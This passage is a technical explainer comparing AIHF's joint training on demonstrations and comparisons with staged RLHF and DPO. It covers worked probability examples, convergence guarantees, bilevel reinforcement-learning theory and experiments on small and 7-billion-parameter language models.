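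The demonstration weight w1 can also undo the advantage of joint training. AIHF averages the log-likelihood within each dataset before combining them, so the joint policy writes A with a probability of

(w1 · p_D + p_P) / (w1 + 1)

With 100 demonstrations and 10 comparisons, the joint estimate is 51% only when w1 is 10. It rises to 55% when w1 is 1, and to 59.9%, almost exactly the staged result, when w1 is 0.01. A developer therefore can't assume that joint training weights the two datasets by their size.

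### When both datasets favour the same answer

Suppose now that both datasets are large and both split 60/40 in favour of A. Pooling them gives 60%. With β at 1, the staged policy multiplies the two sets of odds:

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

Xiao and colleagues derive this product rule and call the resulting gap an algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They want a policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it. In their example, a restaurant chain is deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and it should get different advice if its customers split 90/10 than if they split 20/80. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims for policies proportional to the population's preferences instead of the highest possible win rate.

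By that standard, the correct figure is 60%, not 69%. Tuning β doesn't solve the problem, because any finite β leaves the staged policy above 60%. *Beyond RLHF* reports a similar failure in a simulation where people's choices directly reflect the target policy. RLHF didn't converge to that target even with β tuned separately for each sample size.

A developer who wants as many users as possible to get the answer they prefer would rank the policies differently.

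| Policy | Writes A | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 60% | 52% |
| Staged, β = 1 | 69% | 54% |
| Always A | 100% | 60% |

The staged policy is slightly better on this measure because it favours the majority more strongly, though always writing A is better still. A developer can move the policy from either method towards always writing A by lowering β for the final round of policy training.

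Whether to multiply the odds depends on what the numbers mean. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), multiplication requires two calibrated probabilities of the same claim that start from the same prior and rest on independent evidence. If two independent checks each start from even odds and put the probability that A is factually correct at 60%, the combined probability is 69%. But if the shared prior was already 60% and neither check added any evidence, multiplying still gives 69%, and the prior odds must be divided out to get back to 60%. Shares of people don't combine by multiplication. If two surveys each find that 60% of people prefer A, the share is still 60%.

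Multiplication also makes sense when demonstrations and comparisons measure different qualities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence about each response. Suppose experts write A and B equally often, A has a 90% probability of being inoffensive and B has a 60% probability, and the reward is the log of that probability. The updated probability of A is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. This is the correct probability that an expert's answer is A given that it is inoffensive, so averaging the two sources would be a mistake. AIHF's argument for averaging therefore depends on its assumption that one reward explains both the experts' writing and the raters' choices.

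In real language models, the reference usually has much more influence than in these examples. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is responsible, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. If the reference gives A 99% of the pair's combined probability and people prefer B 60% of the time, the staged policy at β = 1 still produces A rather than B 98.5% of the time.

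### Biased demonstrators

Experts may not share the preferences of the system's users. Suppose that users like A and B equally, but experts tend to write A. The experts' 100 demonstrations split 70/30, while 10 comparisons by users split 5/5. The joint estimate is 75/110, or 68%. The staged policy is no better, since it writes A 70% of the time. The comparisons alone would give the correct 50%.

Collecting more demonstrations from the same experts makes the joint estimate slightly worse. With 1,000 demonstrations, it is 705/1,010, or 69.8%. Its standard deviation falls from about 4 points to 1.4, so the wrong estimate looks more certain. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) describes the same trade-off in statistics, where enough external data makes the variance small but may leave a large bias. Collecting more comparisons improves the estimate. With the original 100 demonstrations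 and 1,000 evenly split comparisons, the joint estimate is 570/1,100, or 52%.

Some bias is worth accepting when comparisons are scarce. An estimate from ten comparisons alone has a standard deviation of 16 points. Adding 100 demonstrations reduces the expected squared error if the experts' bias is below about 17 points, so the 20-point bias in this example is slightly too large. With 100 comparisons, the limit falls to 7 points. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) finds a similar pattern when adding observational records to a randomised medical trial to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. Simple pooling did better than a more careful method when the observational records were nearly unbiased. Pooling lost this advantage at a bias between 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations with a trial sample of 300, and between 0.25 and 0.5 with a sample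 of 3,000.

Lowering w1 limits the damage. If each demonstration counts a tenth as much as a comparison, the joint estimate falls from 68% to 60%. Another common adjustment can make the estimate worse. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which concerns robots, gives demonstrations their own rationality coefficient, which is lower when demonstrators choose less consistently. This makes sense when the inconsistency is noise, such as an unsteady hand on the controls. But if a developer halves the coefficient in the example, the model treats the 70/30 split as a noisy sign of a stronger preference, and the estimate rises to 77%.

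When a bias affects only one kind of feedback, it may be better to rely on another kind. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that a person with mistaken beliefs about how a robot moves will give poor demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning a path. The same person might still compare two finished movements accurately.

### Fifty actions with missing demonstrations

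Li and colleagues also simulate a problem with 50 actions whose true rewards are nearly equal, so a good policy should choose among them almost evenly. The data consists of 2,000 demonstrations and 200 comparisons for each pair of actions, but some actions never appear in the demonstrations. SFT copies the demonstrated frequencies, so it gives those actions zero probability. Reinforcement learning then multiplies that probability by exp(r/β), which leaves it at zero, so the staged policy never takes these actions however often they win comparisons. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly proves that if the reference policy has no chance of solving a problem, the best policy under a KL penalty has none either.

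The joint policy does choose the missing actions. Setting the gradient of the joint likelihood to zero gives each action i the probability

π(i) = (d_i + w_i) / (D + Σ_j n_ij / (π(i) + π(j)))

where d_i is the number of demonstrations of the action, w_i is the number of comparisons it wins, and n_ij is the number of comparisons between actions i and j. An action with no demonstrations still gets a positive probability from its wins.

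The demonstrations contribute little to this result. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, for a total of 245,000 comparisons. When the policy is nearly even, the sum in the denominator is also about 245,000, compared with 2,000 for D. If every record counts equally, the demonstrations have less than 1% of the weight, and comparisons with a uniform reference would do about as well on their own. The missing actions can't be due to chance. If experts choose almost evenly, 2,000 demonstrations should include each action about 40 times, so the simulation represents a systematic gap in what experts demonstrate.

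*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model with an ordinary softmax gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a nonzero probability. SFT on polite emails also makes other polite emails more likely, including ones no expert wrote. The complete failure in the simulation comes from treating the actions as unrelated and copying their frequencies.

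A milder version of the problem can still occur. Suppose SFT makes one answer 50 times less likely than another that people like just as much. The comparisons correctly show no difference, so both answers get the same reward, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 50 to 1 for every value of β.

Very rare answers are also hard to find by sampling. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces. Wu and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained with verifiable rewards, allowing more than 1,000 attempts per question in their main comparisons. Across six models, at most 2% of the questions that the trained model solved were ones that the original model had never solved. They also trained one base model on the same dataset with SFT and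 with reinforcement learning. SFT maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

Demonstrations can thus make a policy more likely to produce answers it would otherwise rarely give. Joint training has no special advantage for good answers that are missing from the demonstrations because, like staged training, it improves the policy by sampling.

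## What the theory guarantees and what it leaves open

In the worked examples, every optimisation ran to completion, but in practice AIHF updates its reward model with responses from a partly trained policy. Li and colleagues prove that the training loop still converges under certain assumptions, a result they describe as a finite-time performance guarantee. This guarantee does not establish how much human data is enough.

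### Finite time and finite data

In the earlier example with ten comparisons, the best-fitting reward gives A a lead of 0.41 points, while the true lead is zero. A finite-time guarantee limits how far the learned lead can be from 0.41 after a given number of updates. A finite-sample guarantee limits how far the best-fitting lead can be from the true lead, given ten comparisons. Longer training reduces the first error but not the second, which shrinks only with more data.

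The word "sample" adds to the confusion, because reinforcement learning researchers also use it for the steps a policy takes in its environment. A paper's "sample complexity" may therefore count simulator steps or generated responses, which take computing time, rather than human labels.

AIHF's theorem is a finite-time guarantee. The numbers of comparisons and demonstrations don't appear in it, so it holds whether there are ten comparisons or ten million.

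### The convergence theorem

Let θ_k be the reward model's parameters after k updates, π_(k+1) the policy that AIHF has trained by then, and π_θk the best possible policy for that reward. L is the joint objective. Suppose a developer plans K iterations in total and gives the reward model a step size proportional to 1/K^σ, for some σ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues prove that

average policy error = O(1/K) + O(1/K^σ)

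average of ‖∇L(θ_k)‖² = O(1/K^σ) + O(1/K^(1−σ)) + O(1/K)

where O(1/K) means at most some constant divided by K. The policy error is the largest difference between log π_(k+1) and log π_θk over all states and actions. This is a strict measure, since an error of 0.1 means that every action's probability, however rare the action, is within about 11% of its ideal value. The second line concerns the gradient of the joint objective, which is zero at a stationary point, where small changes to the reward model no longer improve the fit.

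| σ | Policy error shrinks as | Squared gradient shrinks as |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | K^(−1/4) | K^(−1/4) |
| 1/2 | K^(−1/2) | K^(−1/2) |
| 3/4 | K^(−3/4) | K^(−1/4) |

The best choice for the gradient is σ = 1/2, and quadrupling the number of iterations then halves both bounds. The bound on the gradient itself, rather than its square, shrinks only as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many iterations. Both bounds apply to averages over the whole run, so at least one iteration must do as well as the average, but it may not be the last one.

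### What the proof assumes

Li and colleagues assume that the environment mixes, meaning that under any policy, every state can be reached from every other and the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. If the influence falls by 10% per step, for example, less than 1% remains after 50 steps. A robot that falls and can't get up violates this assumption unless the simulator restarts it. Text generation also violates it if the state is the text so far, because the text only gets longer and so never returns to an earlier state. Treating the end of each response as the start of a new prompt can fix this.

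The guarantees also require the reward to be smooth. The size of its gradient with respect to the parameters must stay below a fixed limit, and the gradient must change gradually as the parameters change. A weighted sum of bounded features meets both conditions. An ordinary neural network usually doesn't, because the gradient for one layer's weights grows with the size of the next layer's weights. The Hopper reward network also fails the second condition, because its gradient can jump when a unit switches between outputting zero and outputting a weighted sum.

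The third requirement appears only in the proof. Each round of policy training must produce exactly

π_(k+1)(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q_k(s, a) / β)

where Q_k(s, a) is the long-run reward, minus KL penalties, of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. PPO and soft actor-critic only approximate this update. If we treat a whole response as a single action, as theoretical work on language models often does, Q_k is simply the reward, and one update gives the best policy exactly. The policy error is then always zero, but only because we have assumed that someone can compute Z(x), the sum over all possible responses.

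### Why the loop converges

The proof relies on the policy adapting faster than the reward changes. With a fixed reward, each exact update multiplies the error in the policy's long-run values by at most γ, the discount factor, which is below 1. Each reward update then moves the target by an amount proportional to the reward model's step size α. If e_k is the error after k rounds,

e_k ≤ γ · e_(k−1) + c · α

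for some constant c. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each reward update moves the target by 0.01. The error settles at or below 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. If the updates are ten times smaller, the limit is 0.01. The policy therefore never needs to finish training, as long as the reward model moves slowly enough.

The reward model's gradient is slightly wrong because it is computed from the responses of a policy that is not quite the best one for the current reward. Li and colleagues show that each reward update still improves the joint objective by about α‖∇L‖², minus one term from the policy's error and another from the curvature of the objective. The objective is a log-likelihood, so it can't rise above zero. This limits the total improvement over the run, so the gradient can't stay large for too long. Larger steps reach this limit sooner but increase both subtracted terms, and σ = 1/2 balances these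 effects.

The recursion also shows that if policy training falls short of the exact update by ε in long-run value in every round, the error no longer goes to zero but can remain as high as ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is a hundred times the shortfall of a single round. Adding more rounds therefore can't make up for training the policy too little between reward updates.

### What doesn't follow from the theorem

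A stationary point may be a poor local optimum or a saddle point. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, both likelihoods are concave and every stationary point is a global optimum, but this isn't true of neural networks in general. The gradient can also approach zero without the reward model converging. For example, if the model ranks all its comparisons correctly, training can satisfy the theorem while the rewards grow without bound.

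Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the reward is close to what people value. In the earlier example with quality and length, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both stationary points of the comparison loss, but the second set trains the policy to pad its answers.

The theorem also does not favour joint training over the staged pipeline, since it covers the staged method too, where the demonstration weight w1 is zero. The staged policy has a faster guarantee, because its reward stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Under the same assumption of exact updates, its error shrinks by a factor of γ every round, so with γ at 0.9, less than 0.003% of the error remains after 100 rounds. The bound for joint training falls only to a tenth of its K = 1 value over the same 100 rounds.

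The bound's constants are also a problem. One contains √(|S||A|), the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. For a small grid with 100 states and four actions, this is 20. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, there are about 10^45 combinations of state and action for a single prompt, and the square root is about 3 × 10^22. The bound shrinks as K^(−1/2), where K is the number of iterations, so cancelling that factor would take around 10^45 iterations. For Hopper, whose positions, speeds and torques vary continuously, the factor is infinite. Another part of the bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)^5, which is ten billion when γ is 0.99.

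The bound describes a worst case, so AIHF may need fewer iterations than these numbers suggest. The factor √(|S||A|) enters when the proof converts the largest error over all states and actions into a total over the whole table. A sharper proof could probably remove this factor, because the discount factor alone limits how far a small change in the policy can shift the states it visits. As it stands, the theorem is a reason to think that the alternating updates are sound in principle, but nobody can use it to choose how many iterations to run.

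### Newer results on bilevel reinforcement learning

Several papers from 2026 study the same kind of nested problem under different assumptions. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact policy update with one that a computer can carry out. Its algorithm estimates long-run values from observed steps and updates these estimates, the policy and the outer variable (here the reward) in a single loop. When the policy's objective includes a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, the algorithm brings the squared gradient below ε after about 1/ε³ environment steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about eight times as many steps.

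They also solve the harder problem without a fixed bonus, where there may be more than one optimal policy. If answers A and B have equal rewards, every mixture of them is optimal, and the outer objective depends on which mixture the policy converges to. Their algorithm starts with a bonus for variety and gradually reduces it to zero. They prove that the policy then approaches the most varied optimal policy, which in this example is an even split between A and B. This takes about 1/ε¹⁰ steps, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by about 1,024. AIHF keeps its KL penalty throughout and doesn't face this problem, so the 1/ε³ result is more relevant.

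AIHF's theorem implies about 1/ε² iterations, which looks better, but it doesn't count the computation needed for the exact policy update in each iteration. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues also design their algorithm to keep improving however long it runs, whereas AIHF's step size depends on the total number of iterations, K, which the developer fixes in advance. Their analysis still requires finite sets of states and actions, a mixing environment and a starting distribution that covers every state. Like AIHF's, it guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

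*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) starts from the fact that a real policy is a network with limited capacity, which may also have to satisfy constraints such as a safety budget. The best policy can then change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. For example, without a KL penalty, raising A's reward from 0.001 below B's to 0.001 above it changes the optimal policy from never writing A to always writing A. A gradient that assumes the policy responds smoothly is meaningless at such a jump.

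They avoid the problem by judging a reward by the policy that a particular training algorithm produces on average, rather than by the reward's best policy. To get a gradient, they replace every reward the algorithm receives with a random value whose mean is the original reward. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%. The reward model then affects training only through these probabilities, so a standard formula gives the gradient without differentiating through the training run.

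The number of environment samples grows as 1/ε⁸ if the policy and the outer problem must both reach accuracy ε. Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples for the policy and four times as many for the outer problem. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state. The analysis is closer than AIHF's theorem to how developers train policies, because it studies the partly trained policy itself instead of treating it as an approximation error.

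Convergence proofs for problems with constraints commonly assume that the inner problem is well behaved at every value of the outer variable. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*. Mingyi Hong co-wrote both this paper and AIHF. A simple case shows why the assumption is strong. Suppose the inner problem is to choose the number y closest to x, with y at most 1. The solution equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so it has a kink at x = 1. Changing the limit slightly moves the kink but doesn't remove it.

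Jiang and colleagues prove that there are problems in which no sufficiently small change makes the usual conditions hold everywhere. If the conditions only have to hold at almost every value, a small random change to the problem is enough with probability one. This weaker requirement is of limited use because the formulas for the gradient become unreliable in a whole neighbourhood around each exception. The criticism doesn't apply to the basic form of AIHF, because its only constraints are that probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the KL penalty gives a unique best policy that varies smoothly with the reward. It would apply if a developer added a safety budget to the policy's training.

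### What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Finite-sample theory is more developed for imitating an expert than for recovering the expert's reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the theory of behaviour cloning as fairly complete. It cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and the imitator's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is one minus the sum of √(pq). It is zero for identical distributions and about 0.005 between a 50/50 and a 60/40 split. The result requires a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's and isn't too large.

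Inverse reinforcement learning might do better because it can also use the environment. The same paper derives improved guarantees for linear rewards but describes the statistical effect of entropy regularisation as poorly understood. AIHF's KL penalty is closely related to entropy regularisation, so this gap directly affects joint training.

Recovering the reward is harder because many rewards explain the same behaviour. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) concludes that imitation is a strictly easier problem. It adds that earlier methods with guarantees either had to learn how the environment responds to actions, which takes exponentially more data as the state gets more complex, or required an environment without randomness. Language models satisfy the second condition because adding a token to a text always has the same result. *Statistical analysis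 of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one of the rewards that explain the behaviour, the least-squares representative, and proves finite-sample bounds for estimating it. This reward may not be the one the expert has in mind.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the recovered reward into two parts, one from estimating the expert's policy and one from estimating long-run values. Its error bound multiplies the policy part by 1/(1 − γ) and by a coverage factor. With γ at 0.99, even a 1% error in the estimated log-probabilities could become an error of about one point in the reward, before multiplying by the coverage factor. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study learning from comparisons alone in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They also split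 the error into two parts, one that more comparisons remove and one caused by a faulty model of the environment.

### A linear programme for demonstrations and comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, combine preferences and demonstrations in one framework with finite-sample guarantees. They describe the set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, rather than searching for the single most likely reward.

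Their method represents a policy by d(s, a), the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a. The expected reward is then the sum of r(s, a) · d(s, a), which is linear in d, so finding the best policy is a linear programme. Linear programmes come with a test of optimality. The expert's d is optimal for a reward r if there are state values v such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (average of v over next states), for every state and action

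(1 − γ) · (average of v over starting states) = sum of r(s, a) · d(s, a)

Both conditions are linear in r and v, so the rewards that satisfy them form a convex set that standard software can search. Kim and colleagues estimate d and the transitions by counting events in the expert's trajectories, and they loosen the conditions slightly to allow for errors in these estimates.

The method and AIHF can assign different rewards based on the same expert choices. Suppose an expert writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Under AIHF's model, with β at 1 and an even reference, A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. In the linear programme, an optimal expert mixes two answers only if they are equally good, so A and B must have the same reward under the exact conditions. If the expert may fall short of the optimum by 0.1, A's reward can be up to 0.25 points higher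 than B's, or up to 0.17 points lower.

Kim and colleagues prove that, under every reward in their estimated set, the expert's policy falls short of the best policy by at most about √(|S||A|/N), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and N is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The proof assumes independent trajectories from one expert, finite sets of states and actions, and enough coverage. With 100 states and four actions, 40,000 trajectories give a bound of 0.1 before constants and logarithmic factors, and halving the bound takes 160,000 trajectories. Text has so many states and actions that this bound is as uninformative as AIHF's.

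Another weakness of the guarantee is that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it perfectly, since every policy, including the expert's, is then optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the reward in the set under which the expert most outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. Comparisons can also help, because each one adds a linear constraint on the total rewards of two trajectories. Requiring the preferred trajectory's total to be higher by some margin excludes the all-zero reward. This step doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which is an advantage if that model is wrong.

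A separate proven bound covers how well rewards fitted to comparisons rank new pairs of trajectories. But the two bounds treat comparisons and demonstrations separately, so they don't show how many comparisons a demonstration can replace, which a developer considering joint training would need to know.

### Demonstrations first, preferences later

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) relates demonstrations to preferences, but for a method that uses them in stages rather than jointly. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. It then forms a set of policies around the imitating policy, large enough to contain the expert's policy with high probability. In each later round, it picks two policies from this set, shows a person one trajectory from each, and uses the person's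 preference to update a linear reward. More demonstrations shrink the set, which leaves fewer policies to compare.

They measure regret, the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one over T rounds. With n demonstrations, it is at most about

√T · √(log(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n · γ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability in the expert's visits. The table leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors, with T at 1,000 and γ_min at 0.01.

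| Demonstrations | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 32 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

For a fixed T, the regret goes to zero as the number of demonstrations n grows. This relies on the strong assumption that the demonstrators already follow the best policy for the reward that people use when comparing. Under this assumption, imitating unlimited demonstrations would be perfect and preferences would add nothing. If instead experts prefer A while users like A and B equally, more demonstrations shrink the set of candidate policies around the experts' policy until it excludes the one that users want, and no number of comparisons can restore it.

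The constants are again large. In an environment with 25 states, four actions and ten-step trajectories, with γ_min still at 0.01, the formula for a 95% boundary gives a radius of 3.8 after a million demonstrations. Two policies can be at most about 1.4 apart by this measure, so the boundary excludes no policies. The theorem shows how demonstrations can reduce the need for comparisons, but a practical version has to set the boundary another way. BRIDGE never fits its reward to the demonstrations, so it is evidence that a staged method can make good use of both demonstrations and comparisons.

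### When a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons

Full AIHF trains an explicit reward model, while Direct AIHF, like DPO, trains only the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) compares standard RLHF with DPO, which is relevant to this choice although the paper doesn't consider demonstrations. With unlimited preference comparisons, which method performs better depends on which network, the reward model or the policy, is too limited to represent its ideal solution.

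| | Reward model is adequate | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is adequate | Both equally good | DPO at least as good |
| Policy is too limited | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When comparisons are limited, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO because rewards are often simpler than the policies they lead to. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns one point only if the second is "Professor". The reference model follows "Dear" with "Professor" 90% of the time and "Hey" with "Professor" 10% of the time. A reward model can ignore the first token, but the best policy with β at 1 has to raise the odds of "Dear" over "Hey" by a factor of (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or 2.2, because "Dear" is more likely to lead to the reward. DPO has to learn this from the comparisons, along with everything else about how the reference model continues a text.

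Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. Suppose the reward depends on only k of the first token's d features. After n comparisons, a reward model that searches for the best k features has a squared error of about k · log(d)/n. Any estimator for DPO has a squared error of at least about d/n once n exceeds roughly d². If d is 2,048 and k is 10, the reward model needs about 27 times fewer comparisons than DPO, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues also cite a study in which a good reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If k is 100, or about 5% of 2,048, the reward model needs only about 2.7 times fewer comparisons.

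Even this smaller advantage requires searching over sets of features, which is too slow for large d. A faster method, which penalises large weights, has a bound of √(k · log(d)/n). In the range where the DPO result holds, this bound is worse than DPO's d/n. With 2,048 features, 100 of them relevant, and 4.2 million comparisons, it is about 28 times larger. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for an ideal reward model, but not for one that developers could train efficiently. The proof also treats the weights for the second token as known, and it doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens.

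An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives the idea some support. They trained GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons fell, a separate reward model did better than the reward implied by a DPO policy at judging both which answer was better and which was safer. This is a reason to prefer full AIHF to Direct AIHF when comparisons are scarce, provided the developer has the resources to train the extra network.

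Their analysis also offers some support for alternating between reward and policy updates. They construct a case in which the reward model and the policy are equally limited and an online version of DPO outperforms both ordinary DPO and RLHF. A limited reward model can't be accurate everywhere, but sampling from the current policy makes it accurate on the kinds of responses that policy produces. Online DPO collects new preference labels for those samples, whereas AIHF can be expected to benefit in the same way only while its demonstrations are better than the policy's responses.

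## Evidence from language models

No theorem establishes how many comparisons a demonstration can replace, so the case for joint training depends on experiments. Li and colleagues tested AIHF on small chatbots, movie reviews with a known reward, and a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The chatbots are Pythia and Mistral models from 2023, which are far weaker than current systems, and no people judged the results.

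### Small chatbots

Anthropic-HH is a public dataset of paired answers from language models with 52 billion parameters. In each pair, a person chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. Li and colleagues used 10,000 of the preferred answers as demonstrations, discarding the rejected answers paired with them. They used the rest of the data for comparisons and for reinforcement learning prompts.

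The trained policies were Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, each paired with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters. A separate public reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the answers. The table shows its average scores for the 1-billion-parameter policy over three trials, with the spread between trials. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss.

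| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
| Self-play AIHF | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Staged RLHF | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| AIHF | 1.17 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.07 |

AIHF leads staged RLHF by 0.46 points with 5,000 comparisons and by 0.29 with 10,000. Both leads are about three times the larger of the two spreads, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain them. If the judge's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, AIHF's answer would win about 61% of the time with 5,000 comparisons and about 57% with 10,000.

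Doubling the comparisons from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the staged pipeline's score by 0.19 but AIHF's by only 0.02, and AIHF with 5,000 comparisons did better than the staged pipeline with 10,000. This fits the argument that demonstrations make up for scarce comparisons, and it suggests that AIHF's advantage shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Two dataset sizes are too few to estimate how many comparisons would eliminate that advantage.

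The versions of AIHF that need less computation did much worse than the full method. Direct AIHF performed about as well as staged RLHF with 5,000 comparisons, given the spread in results, but worse with 10,000. Self-play AIHF barely improved on SPIN, which uses no comparisons. A developer therefore can't count on either version to match the full method's gain.

Li and colleagues report that AIHF eventually overtook staged RLHF at all three policy sizes and from two starting points. One starting policy was trained with SFT on the 10,000 demonstrations, and the other on every preferred answer in the dataset, which is far more than 10,000 good answers. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, AIHF also ended closer to its starting policy in KL divergence than staged RLHF, so its higher score didn't come simply from moving further from that policy.

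Judging with a reward model is a weakness because the model has biases of its own. If the judge and the demonstrations both favour long answers, for example, AIHF's score could rise without people liking its answers any better. One of the paper's plots also labels these scores as helpfulness, so they may not reflect harmlessness, the other quality in the dataset.

The staged pipeline also used less information than the dataset contains. Every demonstration originally came with a rejected answer, so a developer could have trained the reward model on 15,000 comparisons instead of 5,000. Leaving out the rejected answers fairly imitates demonstrations that experts wrote from scratch, but the result doesn't show that a developer who already has complete pairs should discard some of the rejected answers.

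A more important gap is that no baseline trains on the pooled data without alternating updates, so the 0.46-point lead could come from the extra data, the alternating updates or both.

### Movie reviews with a known reward

In the second setting, language models completed IMDb movie reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Li and colleagues trained a language model on this reward with PPO and saved it every 500 steps. They sorted the reviews these versions wrote by quality, and used the low- and medium-quality ones for comparisons and the high-quality ones as demonstrations.

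Li and colleagues tested whether each reward model could still accurately score its own policy's writing after training. They trained a policy and a reward model by each method, using 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 demonstrations. Each policy then completed reviews from the test set, and its reward model scored them. The distribution of AIHF's reward scores was close to that of the classifier's scores, while the staged reward model's scores matched poorly.

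Similar score distributions don't prove that a reward model ranks reviews correctly. If the classifier gives two reviews scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the distributions are identical but the ranking is reversed. A mismatch doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong either, because it may reflect only a different zero point or scale. The correlation between the two sets of scores would be a better test.

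The design also favoured AIHF. The comparisons contained no high-quality reviews, so the staged reward model had no training examples of the text a good policy produces, whereas AIHF's reward model had them in the demonstrations. The experiment supports the idea that demonstrations can supply examples that the comparisons lack, but the conditions were ideal because the demonstrations came from a policy trained directly on the true reward. Human experts who write demonstrations may have different goals from the people who later compare answers.

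Another IMDb experiment is more convincing because the classifier scored the policies themselves. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons, AIHF achieved higher true reward than the other methods at almost every KL divergence from the reference policy. It sometimes scored lower early in training and overtook them later, so a developer who compared the methods in a very short trial could have chosen the wrong one.

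### The test with 7 billion parameters

Li and colleagues' largest test of "integrated human feedback" relied on feedback from other language models. They started from mistral-7b-sft-beta, a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat's machine-written conversations. They used 208,000 of these conversations as demonstrations, along with 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, according to Zeng and colleagues.

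The evaluation used six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common-sense reasoning, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives the average of all six and then separates TruthfulQA from the other five.

| Model | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Average of other five |
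|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.46 | 42.96 | 62.76 |
| SPIN | 60.35 | 43.66 | 63.69 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 61.68 | 55.18 | 62.98 |
| IPO | 62.08 | 48.29 | 64.83 |
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 65.19 |
| Direct AIHF | 64.29 | 60.03 | 65.14 |
| Self-play AIHF | 64.50 | 58.29 | 65.74 |
| AIHF | 64.75 | 58.38 | 66.02 |

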